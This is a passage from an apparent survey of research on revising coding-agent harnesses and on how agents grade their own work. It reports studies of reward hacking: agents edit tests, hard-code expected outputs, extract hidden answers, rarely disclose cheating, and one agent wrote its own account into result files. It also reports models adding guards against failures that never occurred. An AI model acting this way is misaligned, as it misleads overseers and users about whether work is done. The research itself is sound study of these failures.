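Two changes therefore eliminated the targeted action, one reduced it, and four did neither. The evidence is weaker for the Astropy list than for the `bin/test` line. Three of the list's ten sessions made the comparison, all in the original group, which would happen by chance 1 time in 12 if the list had no effect. The reduction from the other Astropy change is hard to explain, because no session encountered the outdated time data and the script's list did not include the failures that did occur.

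In the four tests without a reduction, the agent read the file and then met failures that the file did not list. The agent sensibly reran the failing tests on the original code, so the problem was that the lists were incomplete. A list from one session contains only failures in the tests run during that session, whereas the command for running tests stays the same from one report to the next.

An incomplete list of failures can also create work. One Sphinx file included an instruction to assume that the agent had caused any failure not on the list. On an unrelated report, the agent compared its results with the unedited code in four of the five sessions with the file, but in none of the five original sessions. The median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds.

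None of the changes clearly affected whether the agent solved the task, since the two groups never differed by more than one successful session. The tests were also small. Treude and Baltes chose reports on which each problem could occur, so the useful changes would probably help less often on ordinary work.

### Rules for failures that never happened

The general lint proposals recommended a common practice, but an optimiser can also invent a specific failure and add a rule to prevent it. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small board game to measure how often this happens. A model reads the records of several games and chooses from four guards to add to the player's harness. One guard blocks a "special-rule violation", which never occurs unless the researchers insert one. Every move is labelled legal or illegal, and a program checks whether the failure a guard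 is meant to stop actually occurred.

Five models took part, with 12 runs each in most conditions.

| Games shown to the model | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| A real violation | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with some squares played twice | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, with a statement that the labels cover every rule | 0 of 60 |
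| The same games, with an instruction that does not assume failures | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a pattern that resembles no familiar rule, such as a diagonal | 0 of 180 |

In the runs where the models added the guard without cause, they claimed that playing on the same square twice broke a rule. This game has no such rule, though many board games do. The error required a familiar-looking pattern, uncertainty about the rules and an instruction to remove failures. A developer who asks a model to fix an agent's failures without defining "failure" creates the last two conditions.

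The result depends heavily on the model. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake. The models chose from a short menu in a toy game, which is far simpler than editing a real harness.

Wang and colleagues then ran the process for four rounds in which models could add guards but not remove them. When the system accepted any proposal that did not lower the score, the unnecessary guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. The guard could not lower the score because it blocked nothing. When the system accepted only proposals that raised the score, the guard still entered two runs because the model had proposed it together with useful guards.

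A stricter requirement kept it out of all 60 runs, while the useful guards still entered every run. The model had to cite a game containing the failure, and a program checked that the guard would remove that failure. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to the cited game would be a failed run that the system can replay with and without the proposed rule.

This is direct evidence for requiring a confirmed failure before adding a rule, but the evidence for waiting until the failure has happened several times is less direct. The `bin/test` line came from one session, which was enough because a missing program fails every time. Known-failures lists drawn from several sessions would probably have been more complete, but Treude and Baltes did not try this. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that condenses 461 failed runs into 15 rules and loads only those relevant to the current task.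 The paper sets aside another 100 tasks for testing. None of these experiments directly compares rules written after one failure with rules written after several.

### Why instruction files keep growing

People also find it easier to add a rule than to remove one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. The average context file's instruction count grew by 226% over the file's recorded life, and the median file ended with 39 instructions.

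Commits that deleted at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of all removed instructions. Chakrabarti compared growth before and after the first such commit in 52 files. The files started growing again afterward, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction, so deleting it seems risky. In the histories, the chance that someone would delete an instruction fell by half about every 3.1 commits. This has a large effect on how many instructions survive. If the chance of deletion stayed at 6% per commit, fewer than 5% of instructions would last 50 commits. If it started at 6% and halved every 3.1 commits, about 74% would never be deleted. Chakrabarti's own estimate, which leaves out mass rewrites, is 74.5%. With A new instructions per commit and a share S that nobody ever deletes, the file's expected length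 after t commits is roughly

A × S × t,

so it keeps growing even if the project's needs stay the same.

When the reason for an instruction has been lost, testing can't easily show whether the instruction is still needed. Suppose two instructions both tell the agent to use `bin/test`. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both brings back the failed attempts they prevented. Ruling out every such interaction in a file of 39 instructions would mean testing 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

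The proposed remedy is to give each instruction a comment that records why it exists. The model that maintains the file reads the comments, but the agent doing the work does not. In the calendar example, a developer might add the line "For time-zone bugs, look in `export/`" with the comment "Added because an agent changed `to_local` when the fault was in `csv_writer.py`." After someone fixes that bug, the next maintainer can see from the comment that the line is no longer needed.

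Chakrabarti tested this with writing tasks whose requirements a program could check. The model maintaining the prompt could not see the requirements and had to infer them from vague complaints about failed answers. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments contained 211.3% more instructions than the reference prompt, while prompts with comments contained only 1.4% more. Comments limited the length but did not improve the results, as both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference prompt.

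In a shorter version of the experiment, comments from unrelated tasks also kept prompts short, but the share of requirements met was 5.1 percentage points lower than with the correct comments. So almost any comments can lead a maintainer to delete instructions, but it needs accurate comments to delete the right ones.

A small test used context files from real projects, which averaged 111 instructions. Models judged how well an agent's work followed the instructions relevant to each task.

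| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Shortened by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Shortened by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The projects' own rewrites removed the most text and performed worse, which suggests that they deleted instructions the agent still needed. The best version removed only about 17% of the text and did slightly better than the original file. However, the test covered just 11 cases, and following instructions doesn't guarantee correct code.

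A record of each rule's benefit can also help models decide which rules to remove, if the record is accurate. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, models that saw such a record removed 94% of the guards that had no effect. When the researchers falsified the record to show that a useful guard had no benefit, the models removed that guard 96% of the time.

Unneeded rules can cause failures as well as take up space. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a developer's account of 118 agent failures and the growing set of rules that followed. The developer set up a background timer to synchronise files so that agents wouldn't edit out-of-date copies, but the timer caused new failures.

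### Gains that disappear on other benchmarks

A revised harness can do well on new tasks from the benchmark used to develop it and still not help on other benchmarks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of revising a harness, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering. Each method started from the same harness and revised it using the same 120 legal tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. The researchers then ran the finished harnesses on 40 other tasks from the legal benchmark and on three benchmarks of office and professional work.

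| Harness | Development tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI, the researchers' own method | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods improved scores on the 40 new legal tasks by similar amounts, so they would all have passed a conventional test on held-out tasks. On the other benchmarks, only RRSI gained more than a point, and two methods scored lower than the starting harness.

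The text of the harnesses helps explain the difference. Meta-Harness had added 730 words of working instructions that restated how the legal benchmark grades its tasks. TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words, including around 1,000 that apply only to marked-up versions of documents. Neither harness named individual tasks, so a search for task names, like the one Lee and colleagues used when developing Meta-Harness, would not have found the problem. RRSI accepted only four edits, which make the agent check its finished files for faults that can occur in many kinds of work, such as a missing value from the source documents.

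To prevent overfitting, RRSI limits both the edits a model can propose and the ones the system accepts. Early proposals may combine three or four edits, but by the end each contains only one, so that its effect is easier to identify. Another copy of the editing model acts as a critic and rejects edits that contain benchmark-specific material. If changes to a part of the harness have brought no gain for several rounds, the system prompts the editing model to remove them.

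RRSI also measures how much the score varies between tests of the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, two such tests could differ by 3 successes out of 178 attempts, so RRSI gives no credit for a gain of that size. Self-Harness, by comparison, can accept an edit that adds a single success. For gains of more than 3 successes, RRSI limits the increase in tokens to 10%, plus 25% for each additional success. One early edit added 7 successes and used 130% more tokens, which was within its limit of 185%. Another added 3 successes and used 26.1% more tokens, so RRSI rejected it.

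When Xia and colleagues removed all these restrictions, the score on the development tasks rose to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3. Token use rose from 2.42 million to 3.80 million per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness. Removing only the limits on proposals lowered the average to 41.9, and removing only the acceptance rules lowered it to 41.0. These results support the restrictions as a group, but don't show how much removing unhelpful edits contributed on its own.

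Xia and colleagues also tested RRSI on coding. It developed a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and raised the score there from 74.2% to 80.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which had no influence on the edits, the score rose from 82.0% to 83.8%. A second search from the same starting point reached 83.4%. Less than a third of the improvement carried over to this different kind of coding task.

### Written rules, full rewrites and tested edits

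Shah and Kathrotia compared several ways of improving a coding harness on 60 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, an older set of problems similar to SWE-bench Verified. They used 12 reports from SymPy to develop the changes and 8 to decide which to accept. The final test used 40 held-out reports, 20 from SymPy and 20 from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

One method added written rules to the prompt. Another rewrote all four parts of the harness at once, with no acceptance test or token limit. The gated method changed one part at a time and kept the change only if it passed on the validation tasks and stayed under 110,000 tokens per task. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent during development, then ran the same harnesses with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

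| Harness | Solved by Flash, of 40 | Tokens per task, Flash | Solved by Argon, of 40 | Tokens per task, Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 114,800 | 4 | 140,400 |
| Written rules | 1 | 60,500 | 6 | 143,900 |
| Full rewrite | 17 | 451,600 | 12 | 284,700 |
| Gated edits | 16 | 46,700 | 15 | 64,800 |

The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that gated edits outperform full rewrites across models and projects. With Flash, the full rewrite solved one more task overall and two more on Django. With Argon, gated edits solved more tasks on both projects, but a difference of three tasks in 40 could easily be due to chance. The difference in token use is much clearer, because the full rewrite used almost ten times as many tokens as gated edits with Flash and more than four times as many with Argon.

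The large gains over the starting harness are weak evidence of how much a good harness would improve. The starting version allowed only 12 turns and never shortened old output, so most runs used up their turns rereading large files. Giving Flash three attempts and picking the most promising one still solved only two tasks. The rewrite raised the limit to 28 turns, while the gated version kept the 12-turn limit but summarised older output.

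The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of testing each edit, because the gated search had a token limit that the rewrite lacked and used 100 trial runs instead of 24. Shah and Kathrotia cite another experiment in which editing every part at once made the harness worse. In this comparison, that approach produced an expensive harness that solved about as many tasks.

The written rules failed. The first prohibited finishing with an empty or untested change, but with Flash, the number of Django runs that ended this way rose from 3 to 6 out of 20. When the gated harness enforced a similar requirement in code, the number fell to zero. A written instruction can work when it supplies a missing fact, as the line about `bin/test` did, but a model may not follow one meant to change its usual behavior.

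One of the gated edits would have raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. With this edit, the agent solved more development tasks but fewer validation tasks, and it exceeded the token limit, so the system rejected the edit. A held-out test is meant to catch edits like this. But with only eight validation tasks, a single task changes the score by 12.5 points, so the test could also reject a useful edit or accept a harmful one by chance.

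## When an agent grades its own work

Most of the systems that revised harnesses in 2026 took their scores from a benchmark's tests. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug seldom has such tests, so a model often judges the fix instead. The session that wrote the code can review it, or a fresh session of the same model can review it without seeing how it was written. The agent can also write its own tests and treat passing them as proof that the code works. Some developers have a different model review the code, which isn't strictly self-grading but still relies on a model's opinion.

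The self-correction experiments of 2023 measured whether reviewing an answer improved it. A grade can also be used to decide whether to merge a change or stop working, so it matters whether the grade is correct.

### Preference for a model's own output

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each to choose between its own summary of a news article and one by another model or a person. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but doesn't prove it.

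A model may also prefer its own work because the work is better. For code, tests can show whether it is. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined cases in which a model judged two answers and its own was the worse one. On MBPP+, a version of the MBPP programming tasks, 11 models chose their own worse program in 39.6–67.6% of such cases, depending on the model. A model that could not tell the programs apart and chose at random would pick its own 50% of the time, so these rates do not necessarily show strong favouritism.

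In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from guessing by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge chose the replacement. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave another model's wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including the one on MBPP+, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some favouritism remained, as on a set of open-ended requests where Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

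Much of the problem is therefore that models are poor judges of answers to questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote those answers. A second model that can't do the task either may be no better as a judge.

### The same patch, judged in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the work the same and changed only where the model saw it. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. In the first condition, the model rated its patch in the same reply that contained it. In the second, the user asked for a rating in the next message. In the third, the user pasted the patch into a new conversation, with no indication that the model had written it.

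The researchers ran the project's tests to find out which patches worked, then calculated the AUROC of the ratings, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the judge rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next message and 0.89 in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for broken patches.

Khullar and colleagues also planted code comments instructing the model to introduce security flaws, and kept the patches in which it did. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own earlier work.

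Telling the model who wrote a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the patch appearing in the model's own part of the conversation. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model wrote the patches, even if they appeared in the judge's own part of the conversation. A developer who tests a grader on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own. Moving the patch to a new conversation avoids most of this bias, at least for single patches. The experiments did not cover long sessions with many tool calls.

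### Fresh sessions

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on a wider range of work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 samples of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the reviewer reported.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, which saw only the work | 28.6% |
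| Original session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, which also saw the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review there could be due to chance. The fresh session still found only 27% of the planted errors. Because Song planted them, the model was not judging its own mistakes, which may have made its reviews in the original session less biased than usual.

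The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session also beat a single self-review. Song later found that the agent session running the experiment had copied the reviews into the result files itself without saving the raw output, so the study had relied on the agent's own account of its work. For one run, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song could not confirm that they came from real reviews and excluded the run, after which the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

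### Another model as reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft program but could not run any code. It returned either the draft or a corrected program, and hidden tests then checked whether the returned program was correct.

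| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Final pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

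GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points from reviewing its own drafts without running code, so this kind of self-review can help a current model. Claude gained nothing, because only ten of its drafts were wrong and it broke as many correct drafts as it repaired wrong ones.

The final pass rate depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. It was 83–85% when GPT-5.5 reviewed and 90–91% when Claude did. GPT-5.5 lowered the score of Claude's drafts by breaking 13 working programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models also tend to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

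Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5's drafts. But Claude alone scored slightly higher than the pair at about half the cost, so the recommendation makes sense mainly for someone who already has a draft from GPT-5.5. The experiment doesn't show whether a review is better than a second attempt at the same cost.

The way a developer presents the code can also change a model's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) varied one cue at a time, such as the length of an answer or a claim about its source, and found effects large enough to change which model ranked higher. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) suggests that much of the error in model judges' choices comes from the order of the options. A developer can check for this by asking again with the order reversed.

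### Anthropic's builder and evaluator

An engineer at Anthropic describes a harness with separate roles in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). Claude agents that judged their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. This problem was worst for visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

In the engineer's harness, a planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator operates it in a browser as a user would. In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time, and before each one, the generator and evaluator together set the criteria for finished work. The level editor of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The evaluator then scored the result on several measures. If any score fell below the threshold, the evaluator sent the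 work back with a list of faults.

A separate evaluator was lenient by default. In early runs, Claude found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a person's and rewrote its instructions. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

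The engineer asked the full harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. Only one engineer judged the results, and only for one request. The harness also added a planner and much more working time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect.

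With Opus 4.6, the engineer moved the evaluation to the end of each run. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still caught faults on harder ones. In a music program that cost $124 to build, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without recording sound.

### What an accepted patch is worth

Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and its grader accepts 95% of the correct patches and 60% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 patches, the grader accepts 665 of the 700 correct ones and 180 of the 300 incorrect ones, so 79% of the 845 accepted patches are correct. If the grader instead accepts only 10% of the incorrect patches, it accepts 30 of them, and 96% of the accepted patches are correct.

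In general, if p is the share of patches that are right, a the share of right patches that the grader passes and b the share of wrong ones that it passes, then

share of accepted patches that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a and b are equal, the result is p, so the grader adds no information. This is true of a grader that rejects half of all patches at random, even though it seems strict.

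A harness can also make the agent try again until the grader accepts. Every task then ends with an accepted patch, and the system reports complete success, but with the lenient grader still only 79% of the patches are right. The agent needs an average of only 1.2 attempts per task, so the log shows few rejections that would suggest a problem.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the agent has a 95% chance on the easy ones and a 45% chance on the hard ones, which still averages 70%. After retrying with the lenient grader, 97% of the patches for the easy tasks are right but only 56% of those for the hard tasks are, which averages 77%. The result is worse still if the agent misreads a task the same way each time and the grader misreads it that way too.

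### Tests that the system writes itself

Tests are less subjective than a model's general opinion, but someone has to decide what they check. In 2023, Reflexion showed that a model can write a wrong program that passes the model's own tests. HarnessPro, the system Pan, Feng and colleagues describe in *Harness Pro* (2026), uses generated tests to improve a harness without access to correct solutions or official tests.

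For each task, a test-writing agent reads the task description and a trace from the original harness, then writes tests that stay fixed during the search. Other agents diagnose failures, plan changes and edit the harness. The system runs each new version on validation tasks and selects versions by their cost and the share of tasks on which they pass the generated tests. The official tests measure the final harnesses on held-out tasks.

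In a small preliminary experiment, Pan and colleagues compared the generated tests with a model that judged the runs directly. The model caught 41.7% of the failed runs and the tests caught 83.3%, so the model passed about 58% of the wrong work and the tests passed about 17%. These rates are close to those of the two graders in the example above. If both methods passed 95% of right work, and 70% of all work was right, then 79% of the work the model accepted would be right, compared with 93% for the tests.

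These are the official results for GPT-5.5 on the held-out tasks, using the version of HarnessPro that gives priority to performance.

| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2, 59 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, unchanged | 69.5% | 59.0% |
| RHO, which selects by a model's preference between runs | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| HarnessPro without the test writer | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| HarnessPro | 80.8% | 80.7% |

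The official tests confirm that the generated tests helped HarnessPro choose better harnesses. But RHO, an earlier system, came within a point of HarnessPro's score on SWE-Bench Pro using only a model's preferences. An unreliable grader can therefore still be useful for comparing harnesses.

The formula for the share of patches that a grader accepts, b + (a − b)p, helps explain this. If a and b are the same for two harnesses, and a is larger than b, the better harness gets the higher score on average. If one harness succeeds on 70% of tasks and another on 80%, the lenient grader accepts 84.5% and 88.0% of their patches, while the stricter one accepts 69.5% and 78.0%. Both graders put the harnesses in the right order, but the lenient one shrinks a 10-point difference to 3.5 points, which chance could easily hide in a small sample. The order can also be wrong if an edit to one harness makes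 its bad work more convincing, because b then rises for that harness alone.

A pass rate on generated tests can thus indicate which of several harnesses is better, but not how often any of them succeeds. The tests may also repeat mistakes from the run whose trace the test writer read. If the test writer read the trace of the failed calendar fix, it might write more tests for `to_local` and none that export a file. Every harness would then run against the same wrong tests, and the one that edited `to_local` most reliably would score highest.

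### The case for self-grading

A model's review is cheap compared with a person's, and the realistic alternative is often no review at all. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts added about 12 cents per task.

Checking work can also be easier than producing it. The calendar agent had to search a whole project for the fault, but it could have discovered that its fix had failed by exporting one file and reading the times. Checking is not easier when the hard part is understanding what the user wanted, because a grader that misunderstands the request will look for the wrong thing.

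A developer can also measure a grader's errors and correct for them. People label a sample of patches as right or wrong, which gives estimates of a and b. If the grader accepts a share A of all patches, the true success rate is

p = (A − b) / (a − b).

For the lenient grader, this gives (0.845 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 70%. The correction is more dependable for a stricter grader. If the estimate of b is 5 points too low, the calculated success rate becomes 74% for the lenient grader but only 72% for the strict one.

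The estimates have to come from the agent's own patches, in the same conversation format the grader will use, because Khullar and colleagues found that the grader's accuracy depends on both. A single average can also hide errors. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the share of programs that pass their tests from the share the judge calls correct. If a judge wrongly accepts seven programs and wrongly rejects seven others, the difference is zero even though the judge made 14 mistakes.

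However, the overall success rate doesn't show which patches are wrong. A team can use it to decide whether the agent is reliable enough for a kind of task, but still needs another check where one bad patch would do serious damage.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Some work has no test at all, such as research on an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 for model calls and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

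The agents did the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on rented machines. But the authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. For example, one agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect changed data, then concluded that no such signal could work.

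Each agent could send its paper for review to a copy of the model that saw only the finished document and a review form. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as hand-picked test cases. But it was still too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed serious faults beside minor ones without making clear which mattered most.

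The agents responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both runs ended with more than half the money for model calls unspent. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, produced similar failures.

Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor research or would have rejected anything. In the terms used above, they have evidence that b is low but none about a. The study has only two questions. The human reviewers had already answered these questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to keep revising work that their own reviewer had rejected.

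## Agents that game the check or alter it, and how checks are kept separate

A model that grades its own patch too generously may still have tried to do the task. Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. In other cases they change the check itself, which is tampering.

In the original calendar run, the twelve tests passed because none of them exported a file. The agent did not exploit that gap, so the result was an accidental grading error. Suppose the project also had a test that exports one meeting and expects the time "09:00". An agent could game this test by making the export code write "09:00" for any meeting with that title, or tamper with it by changing the expected time to UTC. In all three cases, the tests pass but users still get the wrong times.

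A better test corrects an honest error. Hiding tests from an agent makes it hard to fit code to them, and denying write access to the test files prevents the agent from editing them. None of these remedies depends on the agent's intent. An agent may change a test because it believes, sometimes correctly, that the test is wrong.

### Why a loop selects for both

A system that revises a harness usually keeps the version with the highest score. As with a model grader, that score is b + (a − b)p, where p is the share of tasks done correctly, and a and b are the shares of correct and incorrect work that the check accepts. An edit can raise the score by raising p, as intended, or by raising b. Suppose a harness does 60% of tasks correctly, and the check accepts all correct work and 10% of incorrect work, for a score of 64%. One edit raises p to 65%, which brings the score to 68.5%. Another leaves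 p unchanged but makes the check accept 30% of incorrect work, which brings the score to 72%, so the system keeps that edit instead.

The damage then grows, because each extra point of real success adds only a − b points to the score. If an edit makes the check accept everything, every later version scores 100%, and the score no longer distinguishes good edits from bad ones.

A search can select such edits even when they are rare. A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 harnesses. If each had a 2% chance of containing a shortcut, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70%. Because the search selects for high scores, it would favor a harness whose shortcut raised its score. Shah and Kathrotia describe searches that produced lookup tables, which passed every visible test and failed completely on hidden ones. The same kind of selection favored tampering in the Darwin Gödel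 Machine, which removed the records its check relied on.

### ImpossibleBench

It's usually hard to tell whether a patch passes because it solves the task or because it games the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers, and the changed test expects 3 for an input whose right answer is 2. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

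The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in two versions. The "one-off" version has a single wrong expected value in its tests, while the "conflicting" version has tests that require two different results for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed any changed test that passed with the developers' own fix or with the code left unfixed.

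The agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed to leave them alone, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. These are some of the results.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
| o3 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 49% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |

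Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing special cases into the program for the tested inputs.

The instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so it's debatable whether every pass under that prompt was a cheat. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the specification and the ban on changing tests.

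These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly but can still get a pass, so they shouldn't be read as the share of everyday bug fixes that are fraudulent.

### Models from 2026

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench part with three newer Claude models. On the one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90 attempts (43%), Opus 5.5 in 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 60. None of the three models passed a conflicting task. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, but here Sonnet, the middle model, cheated far more than Opus, the strongest.

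Every cheat was a special case written into the program. The median cheat came at the fourth turn, and 16 of 55 were in the first version the agent wrote, before it had run any tests. A monitor triggered only by a series of failed tests would therefore miss many of them. Repeated failure may still contribute to cheating, since Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

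Adding one sentence to the prompt again reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet's cheats fell from 22 to 8 with a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 with only "This session is recorded.", and to 1 with an instruction not to write special cases for tests. The number of original, solvable tasks it passed did not measurably change. This precaution takes little effort, but a single researcher ran the study, on short contest problems.

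Agents rarely volunteered that they had cheated. Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of 52 cheating runs while they worked, but when Ghosh asked for a final report, all 55 reports on cheating runs disclosed it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which used different impossible coding tasks, found that agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in 27% of cheating runs. In that study, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 coding runs. Watching a model work is therefore more reliable than asking it how it would behave.

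Models also cheat on tasks they could have done honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty such tasks and found attempts to cheat on all but two, and more models tended to try it on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues, whose tasks had all been made impossible, found more cheating on those that were originally easier. The two results may be compatible, because an easier task may let the agent reach the contradictory test sooner if the task is impossible, while difficulty may make a shortcut more attractive if it is possible.

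*Coding or Cheating?* also reports, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Ghosh's results for Sonnet 5.5 are a reason not to extend that conclusion to all Claude models.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

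The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

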